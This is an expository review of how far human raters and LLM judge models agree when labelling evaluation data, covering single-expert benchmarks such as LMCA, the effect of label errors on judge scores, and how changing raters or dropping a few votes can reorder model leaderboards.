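For language and hallucinations, the model judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Independent noise can't produce that pattern, so the judges must share something that people don't. The gap was smaller for task quality.

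Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the judges agree on something people give little weight to. This explanation fits the ratings of language. But whether an answer contains an invented fact isn't a matter of taste, so one group may have missed invented facts that the other caught, and checking the answers would show which group did.

### When the models split and the expert sides with some

Yang and Wang (2026) show in *Benchmark Illusion* that strong models disagree even on questions with an answer key, so a split among models does not show that an item has no right answer. Among models that scored above 60%, pairs of models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, and between 17% and 32% on GPQA, a test of expert-level science. At least one model must be wrong in each disagreement. These models are now old, and more accurate ones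 have less room to differ. Two models that each score 95%, for example, can disagree on at most 10% of questions.

Models can also disagree with each other while sharing a bias. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, but was 0.44 using human graders' scores. The models may all have undervalued something the programme taught. Random errors in their scores could also have shrunk the estimates.

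When there are only two answers to choose from, any split among the models puts at least one in agreement with the expert, so that agreement alone means little. Whether the same models agree with the expert repeatedly is more informative. If they do, and they also perform better on similar items with known answers, the other models are probably making errors. If they agree with the expert only on questions of style, they may just share the expert's taste. If the models that agree with the expert change from item to item, or when the order of the answers is reversed, the answers may be too close in quality to rank.

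Even a few dozen disagreements between two models may be too few to show which one agrees more often with human annotators. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports a test in which models and people judged whether later astronomy papers had answered each of 90 research questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave different labels on 42 of them. A professional annotation team agreed with GPT-4.1 on 18 of these, with GPT-4o on 13, and with neither on 11. The difference between 18 and 13 could easily be due to chance.

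### When nobody agrees

The labels in Mao's study record outcomes rather than preferences. Each label marks a research question as answered, partially addressed, raised by other scientists but still open, or not addressed. The annotation team and Mao, who isn't an astronomer, labelled all 90 questions independently, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.17).

The three older judge models also disagreed widely, except for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which had a kappa of 0.71. Both rarely used the label "answered", so they may agree partly because both default to caution. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used all four labels and still gave the same label on 67 of the 90 questions. Their kappa was 0.60, more than three times the human figure, but each had a kappa of 0.21 with the annotation team and 0.02 with Mao.

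Comparing only the two newer models would have made the labels seem fairly reliable. Mao concludes that the categories were too loosely defined, which would explain why the people disagreed but not why the models agreed. The models may have drawn on similar associations with the labels' names. When Mao replaced the names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, GPT-4.1's kappa with its original labels was 0.57, compared with more than 0.9 when it repeated the task unchanged. Mao didn't run this test on the two newer models.

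Human agreement can also be low because most answers deserve similar scores, as may have happened with the diabetes clinicians' ratings of accuracy. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09, compared with 0.41 for three judge models. But the people were within one point of each other 87–91% of the time on the study's five-point scales.

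Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement depends more on the item or on the task. They asked 33 graduate students to judge the "quality" of chatbot answers, a term they deliberately left undefined. The students rated answers one at a time and also compared the same answers in pairs. The items that caused strong disagreement mostly differed between the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task. But the students never repeated either format, so ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of the difference.

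Experts can agree well when the labels are clear. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, five experts judged proposed laws on qualities such as validity, and their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. So when nobody agrees, it makes sense to check the instructions first, by rewriting them and giving the same items to new raters. If agreement rises, the task was probably unclear. If it doesn't, a good next test is to let raters accept several answers.

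### Comparing one rater with an average

As in the study of programmers' preferences, a judge model can look better than it is when the human baseline is measured differently from the model's score. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 managers to rate AI-written advice on ten business decisions. Each manager gave four scores per decision, including one for how practical the advice was. The average correlation between two managers was 0.158, while the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the managers' average was 0.715.

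Ozturk Birim and colleagues treat the first figure as a benchmark that the judge greatly exceeded. But averaging removes noise, so the matched baseline is each manager's correlation with the average of the other 15. If two managers correlate at r, the expected correlation between one manager and the average of k others is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this is

0.158 × √15 / √(1 + 14 × 0.158) = 0.612 / 1.792 ≈ 0.34

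The formula is only approximate here, because the study used rank correlations and the managers may not have been equally consistent. Even so, the judge's 0.715 is about twice the fair human figure, so the judge matches the group better than a typical manager does. By the same reasoning, the judge would correlate at about 0.33 with a single manager, compared with 0.158 between two managers.

The judge matched the managers' ordering much better than it matched their scores. On a five-point scale, its scores averaged 3.53 and theirs averaged 4.58, and only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the managers' average. The managers' scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which may help explain their low agreement.

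In other studies, a fair comparison reverses the result. For task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.418 between a judge and one person and 0.474 between two people. When they compared the judge with the average of three people, its correlation rose to 0.519, apparently above the human level. But when they compared judges and a held-out person with the same average of two other people, the person's correlation was about 0.55 and the judges' was 0.49.

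## What a benchmark measures when one expert supplies the labels

When a single expert labels every item, a judge model's score is the rate at which it agrees with that expert. Some of the disagreement will come from the expert's careless mistakes, which make differences between judges harder to detect. Some will come from the expert's personal taste, which can cause the benchmark to rank the judges in the wrong order.

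### Random label errors

Suppose each item has one better answer. A judge picks it with probability a, and the expert's label is wrong with probability e. The judge matches the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e). It also matches if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e, so

observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The table shows the result when 15% of the labels are wrong.

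| Judge's true accuracy | Observed score | Share of apparent mistakes that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 100% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 80% | 71% | 41% |
| 60% | 57% | 21% |

A perfect judge can expect 85%, which is the benchmark's ceiling. Every gap between judges shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, so ten points of true accuracy become seven. The order stays the same on average as long as the expert is right more than half the time, but chance can overturn a smaller gap more easily. On 100 items, a judge with 80% accuracy would outscore one with 90% about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% if every label were right. (This assumes that the judges' own mistakes are independent.)

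The last column matters more as models improve. When a judge and the expert disagree, the judge is usually wrong if its accuracy is 60%, but the expert is usually wrong if the judge's accuracy is 90%.

The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the expert's. Both might miss a well-hidden flaw in an argument, and the judge then gets a point for a wrong answer. In the extreme case, a judge that makes exactly the expert's mistakes is right 85% of the time and scores 100%. A score above the ceiling would therefore suggest that the judge shares some of the expert's errors.

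### A consistent taste

Suppose the expert makes no mistakes but strongly prefers short answers. In 70 of 100 pairs, one answer is plainly better. In the other 30, both answers are good, but one is short and the other is thorough. Judge X picks the better answer in 90% of the first group and always picks the thorough answer in the second. Judge Y picks the better answer in 70% of the first group and always picks the short answer in the second.

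| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cases judged correctly, out of 70 | 63 | 49 |
| Matches with this expert on the other 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Score against this expert | 63% | 79% |
| Score against an expert who prefers thorough answers | 93% | 49% |

Judge Y scores 16 points higher than Judge X, although X is much better at spotting a bad answer. More labels from the same expert wouldn't reveal the problem, but labels from someone with different taste would.

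### LMCA's rubric

Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) comes close to having a single expert supply its labels. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, built it to test how well models judge arguments about questions with no answer key, such as whether people have free will. Each item is a critique of a text that takes a position. The team assumes that people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree on whether an objection to it works.

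One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the September 2025 version of the dataset. The next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cooper had rated all but 16 of them.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

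- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique asserts is true
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument
- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point
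- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered

The overall score starts as centrality multiplied by strength. If a position half depends on a claim and the critique half refutes that claim, the score starts at 0.25. The rater then adjusts it for insight, errors and padding.

One text in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what someone believes. According to another critique, the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The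 same raters gave it between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, a disagreement that is hard to attribute to Cooper's taste.

Other ratings depend more on conventions. When a position is ambiguous, the rubric requires raters to give extra weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. An appeal to expert opinion adds nothing to a critique's strength. These rules leave less room for personal taste, but another team could reasonably have chosen different ones. The prompt used for the 2025 ranking of models included the definition of the overall score but not these rules, so models may have lost points for breaking conventions they were never given.

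### The weighted ranking error

That 2025 ranking used the weighted pairwise ranking error, which compares critiques of the same text two at a time. If the model puts a pair in the same order as Cooper, the error is zero. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between Cooper's two ratings, and if it ties them, the error is half that difference. The overall error is the average over the pairs for each text, then over the texts.

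Suppose Cooper rates three critiques 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The model reverses the top two, for a penalty of 0.6, the gap between Cooper's ratings. It orders the other two pairs correctly, so the average penalty across the three pairs is 0.2. If it had reversed only the bottom two, the average would be 0.03.

In September 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.127 for GPT-4.1 and 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings should lose about half of the available points, so GPT-5 lost about 23% of them. Newer and larger models generally did better than others from the same company. This is good evidence that the labels capture something about the quality of arguments as well as one person's quirks, because general ability shouldn't help so much if the labels mostly recorded quirks.

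The measure suits a benchmark with noisy labels. It is unaffected by whether the model is harsher than Cooper overall, and it gives little weight to close pairs, which a rating error is most likely to reverse. It corrects much less for the rater's taste. If a rater consistently dislikes a type of argument, the ratings of good and bad examples can be far apart, and the measure fully penalizes a judge that doesn't share the dislike.

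### Six raters and 52 critiques

To estimate how good Cooper's labels were, the researchers had more people rate a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 texts. Four people, including Cooper, rated all 52, and two others rated 43 and 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at first. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and also in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating because of an argument about the critique, not just because others disagreed.

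The results below use another measure, a weighted average of the distances between two sets of ratings, which is 0 when the ratings are identical. The overall score has half the weight, and the other scales share the rest. For very unclear critiques, only clarity and the overall score count. The final average is the mean of everyone's ratings after the discussion.

| Ratings compared | Distance |
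|---|---|
| Cooper's first ratings and the final average | 0.123 |
| Cooper's rechecked ratings and the final average | 0.077 |
| GPT-5's ratings and the final average | 0.169 |
| GPT-5's ratings and Cooper's first ratings | 0.206 |

Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing her colleagues'. This brought her 0.046 closer to the final average, as much as the whole gap between her first ratings and GPT-5's. Rechecking her own ratings therefore removed a lot of noise.

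GPT-5 was closer to the final average than to Cooper's first ratings. Some of its apparent error was probably error in the labels, but part of the difference comes from comparing it with an average, as in the study of managers. The margins of error are also wide, about 0.03 for both GPT-5 figures, because there were only 52 critiques.

The raters' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and Cooper's were among the furthest from it. This may have little to do with skill, because she didn't know which critiques were in the test and had rated many of them under earlier versions of the rubric, while most of the others knew and rated theirs at about the same time. Her figure is probably the better guide to the quality of the dataset's ordinary labels.

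The final average includes Cooper's own ratings, which gives her an advantage over GPT-5 in the table. A fairer test is whether GPT-5, the best-performing model in 2025, matched her ratings as closely as her colleagues did. On the 209 critiques that both she and Oesterheld had rated, his distance from her first ratings was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. The two other colleagues with more than 100 shared critiques were also closer to her than GPT-5 was.

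Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or the critique, or from different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less between any two raters, which is still a noticeable gap on a scale from 0 to 1, but three stayed large.

One of these concerned a text claiming that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique's counterexample is two people without legs, one born that way and one whose government removed them at birth. It would be odd, according to the critique, to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and her three colleagues, who differed with her over how compelling the example was, gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If Cooper's rating were the only label, a model that gave 0.73 would be 0.38 away from it,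 despite being within 0.05 of each colleague's rating.

In another case, raters disagreed about whether the author of the original text would already have considered the objection. The text proposed ethnic quotas for every residential district, and the objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. The four overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and Cooper's was 0.45. In the last case, people read a text in two different ways, and each group found the other's reading implausible.

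### The ceiling of 85 and the latest scores

The public leaderboard now uses the correlation that Epoch AI reports, multiplied by 100. This is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. For most critiques, that average is just one person's rating, because there are only 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, so at least 782 critiques have only one.

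Cooper and colleagues use the agreement between experts to estimate that the best possible judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85. This is not a share of correct choices, so its match with the 85% in the earlier example is a coincidence. The effect is similar, though. If the noise in the labels is random, it multiplies every model's correlation by about 0.85 and doesn't change their ranking.

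A ceiling of 85 also implies that a human colleague would score about 72 against Cooper's labels, assuming the two experts' ratings contain equal and independent noise. The correlation between their ratings would then be 0.85 squared, or about 0.72. A model could score higher than a typical colleague and still be almost 13 points below the ceiling.

The latest published result is for the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which weights LMCA at 60% and two other tests at 20% each. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Its LMCA score must have been at least 56, which is what it would have needed with perfect scores on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues describe the top LMCA scores as "well below" the ceiling and loosely expect models to start reaching it in about a year.

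The older ranking error also differs widely between recent models. In a small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 and Qwen 3.6-27B had 0.100 when both reasoned before answering. GPT-5's error of 0.080 came from a different set of critiques, so comparing it with these scores can't show exactly how much models had improved.

### How the design raises and lowers agreement

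The researchers had judge models rate many model-written critiques, then added to the benchmark some on which the best judges disagreed. This selection itself lowers the judges' average agreement with the expert. Suppose two judges each match the expert on 90% of ordinary pairs. When they choose opposite answers, only one of them can match the expert, so they average 50% on those pairs. If such pairs make up a quarter of the benchmark, the judges' average score falls to 80%.

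LMCA scores therefore can't show how often models and experts disagree about arguments in general. The selection may also be unfair to the models used in it, since it added cases that were hard for them but none chosen to be hard for newer models with different weaknesses.

The researchers wanted critiques that the best judges would find difficult, and they also added some that the judges rated highly, both rightly and wrongly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls the selection pressure "fairly weak" because nobody chose critiques to fool Qwen in particular. That argument is reasonable for Qwen, but it doesn't show how much the selection lowered scores for the judges that did the filtering. Reporting separate scores for the selected critiques and the rest would show this.

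Other features of the critiques could also raise a judge's agreement with Cooper. Long critiques by the team are almost always strong, while model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so the researchers warn that a judge could score well just by recognizing who wrote a critique. Cooper normally rated critiques without seeing their source, but she could often tell from the style. If AI-sounding prose lowered her ratings, a judge that also marked it down would score higher.

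Cooper also checked her largest disagreements with the strongest judge models. This can remove many errors from the labels, but it can also make the models look better than they are. Suppose the expert is wrong on 15 of 100 items and a judge is wrong on 20, with unrelated errors. They disagree on 29 items, with the expert wrong on 12 and the judge wrong on 17. Both are wrong on another 3. Before the expert corrects any labels, the judge scores 71%.

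If the expert rechecks the 29 disagreements and corrects all 12 of her errors, only 3 wrong labels remain. The judge's score rises to 83%, 3 points above its true accuracy of 80%, because it gave the same wrong answers as the expert on those 3 items. If the expert also wrongly adopts the judge's answer on 5 of the other 17 disagreements, the score rises to 88%.

The dataset preserves every original rating, and several of the comparisons with GPT-5 use Cooper's first ratings, which partly addresses this concern. When Cooper rechecked the critiques in the rating test, she felt that looking again helped much more than seeing the models' ratings. This was only her impression, since she didn't recheck a comparable set without the models' ratings. Rechecking a random sample of the items on which she and the models agreed would also help, because any errors they shared would be among those items.

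A bigger concern is that the four people who rated all 52 test critiques also co-wrote the paper, so they may share assumptions about what a good argument looks like. They could correct a misreading through discussion, but they were less likely to notice an assumption they all shared.

The researchers reply that the raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This is good evidence that the raters could separate an argument from its conclusion, at least in that case. It doesn't show that they would agree with philosophers from another tradition, and the researchers accept that other raters might have produced different results. The researchers could test this by giving the same 52 critiques and the rubric to people outside their circle.

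### What expertise buys

LMCA has no answer key, so nobody can check how often Cooper is right. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) studied a similar task using reasoning problems with known answers. Teams solved the problems and explained their solutions. Raters then compared two explanations for the same problem and chose the better justified one, with no ties allowed. The researchers counted how often raters chose the explanation from the team with the more accurate answer.

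The novices were 218 online workers. The experts were five postdoctoral researchers and an advanced PhD student, all trained in logic or the psychology of reasoning and experienced in grading students' work. Experts chose the explanation with the more accurate answer 74.4% of the time and novices 62.2%. However, the experts judged only nine of the novices' 17 problems. On those nine, experts chose the more accurate answer 76% of the time and novices 66%, an advantage of about ten percentage points for the experts.

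The advantage varied widely from problem to problem, as these examples show.

| Problem | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an object | 65% | 90% |
| Syllogisms | 77% | 92% |
| Critical reasoning | 87% | 96% |
| Locating a photograph | 60% | 65% |
| Visual patterns | 98% | 93% |
| Probability | 52% | 44% |

In the probability problem, a person without a flying licence belongs to one of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a licence, and in group B, 60% do. One team counted 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, and correctly gave a 67% chance that the person was in group A. Another cited Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for such problems, but calculated the chance for someone with a licence, getting 25%. Only 7% of the teams' answers to this problem were correct, and Marcoci and colleagues suggest that this made good explanations harder to identify.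 Experts may also have given too much credit to explanations that looked technical.

The expert's ten-point advantage in accuracy makes judge models much easier to tell apart. If two judges have true accuracies of 90% and 80%, then under the label-error formula, labels from one expert with 76% accuracy would put them 5.2 points apart, and labels from one novice with 66% accuracy would put them 3.2 points apart. A benchmark would need about 2.6 times as many novice labels as expert labels to separate the two judges equally clearly.

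The study also gives a reason to distrust ceilings based on agreement. If two experts were each right 76% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 64% of pairs. The experts in the study agreed on 81%. Estimating accuracy from that agreement rate, while assuming independent errors, would give 89% for each expert, which is 13 points too high.

The comparison is approximate because the accuracy figures exclude pairs where the two teams did equally well, while the agreement figures include them. A team can also reach the right answer with a poor explanation, so some of the experts' "errors" may have been sound judgements of the reasoning. But experts probably shared some preferences that had little to do with accuracy. For instance, longer explanations tended to accompany better answers, but raters may have relied too much on length. LMCA's ceiling also comes from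 agreement between experts. If its raters share errors, a judge that assessed every argument correctly would score below 85.

It isn't clear that Cooper's expertise is as useful as the logicians'. An expert can solve a logic problem and then look for the explanation that reaches that answer, but can't do this with a question about freedom or voting systems. Six experts are also too few to show how much experts differ from one another.

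### One annotator and 100 pairs

Researchers also use a single person to check a judge model's scores. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what patterns of activity inside a language model represent. GPT-4.1-mini scored how closely each description matched a reference description, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. To validate the scores, one person compared 100 pairs of descriptions and chose the better match in each pair or called a tie.

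The person and the judge agreed exactly on 64 pairs. Li and colleagues then gave partial credit for near misses. For example, if the person called a tie and the judge's scores differed by 0.25, the pair counted as 0.75 of a match. This raised agreement to 81.25%, the only agreement rate reported in the main text.

Partial credit is sensible when a mismatch involves a tie, and the judge and the expert chose opposite winners in only three pairs. But partial credit also raises the agreement a judge would reach by chance, and we can't correct for that without knowing the number of ties. If most of the 64 exact matches were ties, three reversals would be a larger share of the cases where both picked a winner. The sample is also small, so the 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. Without a second annotator, or a second round by the same one, we can't tell whether the 36% disagreement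 comes from the judge or the expert.

Small benchmarks have the same problem with precision. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether models can identify which proposal experienced researchers prefer. It also estimates how accurate such researchers are, for comparison with the models' scores. Even so, a score of 75% on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about nine points.

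Li and colleagues learned more by examining 100 descriptions that the judge had scored 0. They traced only about 27% of these scores to clear errors by the model that wrote the description. Poor reference descriptions accounted for 43.5% and mistakes by the judge for 11%. Most of the rest involved patterns with too few examples to describe well. A language model had written the reference descriptions, so these figures don't apply to an expert's labels. But reading the items a strong model gets "wrong" is also an easy way to look for errors in those labels.

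## When disagreement among raters changes the order of a leaderboard

Raters can disagree about many of the answers on a preference-based leaderboard and still produce the same ranking of models, as long as their disagreements don't favour one model over another.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

MultiPref, one of the two datasets of everyday requests that Zhang and colleagues studied, can be used to test this because two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair of answers. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers by six models. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant subject. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha ranked the six models once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers'.

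The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate label. About 26% of all labels were ties, so two people labeling at random at the same rates would have disagreed on roughly 65%. The experts' kappa was therefore only about 0.2.

Jha's main comparison uses the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and the crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, but their rankings of the six models were identical. On 246 items from MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time and also ranked six models in the same order.

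The 9.2% doesn't show how far experts and crowdworkers differ in taste, because two more experts might also have contradicted the first two. Suppose all raters have the same taste, each picks the worse answer 20% of the time, and nobody calls a tie. Two unanimous pairs of raters would then choose opposite winners 11% of the time. MultiPref has only two experts per item, so it can't show how often one pair of experts would contradict another.

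Jha also ranked the models using all 10,461 pairs, which required a rule for the many cases where two raters in the same group disagreed. In the table, "A, then B, then tie" means the label is A if either rater chose A.

| Rule when two raters disagree | Opposite winners | Models that changed place |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
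| B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The table shows that the rule for settling split votes can change the reported disagreement more than tenfold. Nobody would have a good reason to choose the last rule, though, and Jha attributes its effect to an imbalance in the dataset, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A.

### How reversals cancel out

Suppose a model wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons judged by experts, and crowdworkers judging the same comparisons disagree with the experts on 92. If 46 wins become losses and 46 losses become wins, the disagreements cancel out and the model still wins 60%.

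If 55 wins become losses and only 37 losses become wins, the model has 18 fewer wins and its win rate falls to 58.2%, even though the total number of reversals is the same. A ranking therefore depends on how evenly the reversals are split between wins and losses, which can't be determined from the reversal rate alone.

On MultiPref, disagreements between experts and crowdworkers were spread fairly evenly across the six models. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Random inconsistency alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.0, given how often the labels differed and that each model appeared in about 3,500 comparisons. The rest of the variation probably reflects a real difference between the groups, which more votes wouldn't remove.

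### The chance that two models swap places

Two neighbouring models swap places if changing the raters raises the lower model's win rate, relative to the higher one's, by more than the gap between them. If each model's win rate shifts independently with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the gap shifts with a standard deviation of 1.9 × √2, or about 2.6 points after allowing for rounding.

The closest pair on the MultiPref leaderboard was 0.8 points apart and did not swap places. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the chance of a shift large enough to swap them (0.8 / 2.6 = 0.31 standard deviations) was 38%. For a pair 4.3 points apart, the chance is 5%.

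Jha then estimated the chance that at least one model would change place on a larger leaderboard. If each neighbouring pair has a chance p of swapping, and there are K models, the formula is

chance of at least one swap = 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that one pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | about 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | about 20% | 86% |
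| 20 | 1.1 points | about 34% | 99.97% |

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The models are evenly spaced, and larger leaderboards cover the same 20-point range of win rates as the original six models. In practice, a long leaderboard may cover a wider range, which would leave larger gaps.
- Each model's shift is independent of the others. Two models that write in a similar style would probably gain or lose together, which would make them less likely to swap.
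- Shifts follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation on every leaderboard. Six models are too few to measure that figure well, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.7 points.

The assumption of even spacing also understates the chance of swaps. The real gaps between the six models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps, the same formula gives about 61%, not 28%.

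As support for the 28%, Jha offers a second calculation, in which the comparisons were randomly resampled many times and at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples. The match seems to be a coincidence, because that calculation used the real gaps, for which the formula gives 61%. Resampling also shows how the result might vary if the same groups judged other comparisons, while the formula estimates the effect of a new change of raters.

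The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but agreement on the order of six models is still weak evidence of agreement on a leaderboard with dozens of close competitors. A single swap can also be trivial. On the evenly spaced leaderboard of 20 models, a typical model would move by only one or two places.

### Which raters judge models resemble

If a benchmark replaces people with a judge model, its ranking may match one group's preferences more closely than another's. Jha gave three open models a sample of MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The table covers pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

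| Judge model | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Reversed its choice when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha suggests this could be because developers often train models on crowdworkers' preferences, but had no record of these models' training data to check. Ties are another possible explanation, because if crowdworkers and judges both call few ties, they will agree more often even if their preferences are no more alike.

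The judges' agreement also depended on the answer format. When one judge labelled the same items both with a single symbol and in a structured format, its two labels matched on only 47.2% of items. This effect was much bigger than the lean towards crowdworkers.

Judge models don't always agree more with crowdworkers than with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) studied SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary. The scores of the largest judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

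### When different raters produce a different ranking

SummEval also shows that changing the raters can reorder much more of a leaderboard than two neighbouring systems. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' average scores, depending on which quality they were rating. For crowdworkers, the figure was about 1%, which is what chance alone would produce. A leaderboard built from the crowdworkers' scores would therefore put the 16 systems in an almost arbitrary order.

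Checking whether the crowdworkers agreed with each other wouldn't have revealed the problem, because one crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other four. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article, so some of this agreement may have been about which articles they liked.

It's unclear why the two groups differed so much. They had the same instructions, but the crowdworkers rated the summaries once, on their own, while the experts rated them twice and could see each other's first scores the second time. Expertise may therefore explain only part of the gap. Narayanan also points to earlier work on machine translation, in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems substantially differently, but those two groups also used different rating methods.

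Rankings also shift considerably on larger leaderboards. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. All three work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over.

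Some of these shifts are due to chance, because each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons. But the groups were similar in size, so chance alone wouldn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. A bigger problem is that people chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have wanted the same things from an answer but asked about different subjects.

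Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, found larger shifts in about 89,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 52 models. When they ranked the models separately for each family of languages, the overall top five were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall ranks. Here too, the prompts changed along with the voters, and a model may write better in some languages than others. These studies show that a ranking may not hold for another group of users. Measuring how much of the change comes from the raters requires a design like MultiPref's, in which every rater judges the same answers.

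### Removing two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend heavily on a few votes from a single pool. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The recalculation confirmed each change they report, although a smaller set might sometimes have been enough.

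| Votes | Total | Removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, judge model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
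| MT-Bench, people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In the two decisive votes, one of them had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. These upsets have a large effect because the Bradley–Terry model gives more weight to surprising results. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins over the same opponent.

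The losses might have been mistakes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. GPT-5.1 also judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. But one voter was a student who had asked for creative C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4 suggested technical projects such as compilers, and StripedHyena suggested chatbots and image recognition. The student may have found StripedHyena's ideas more appealing.

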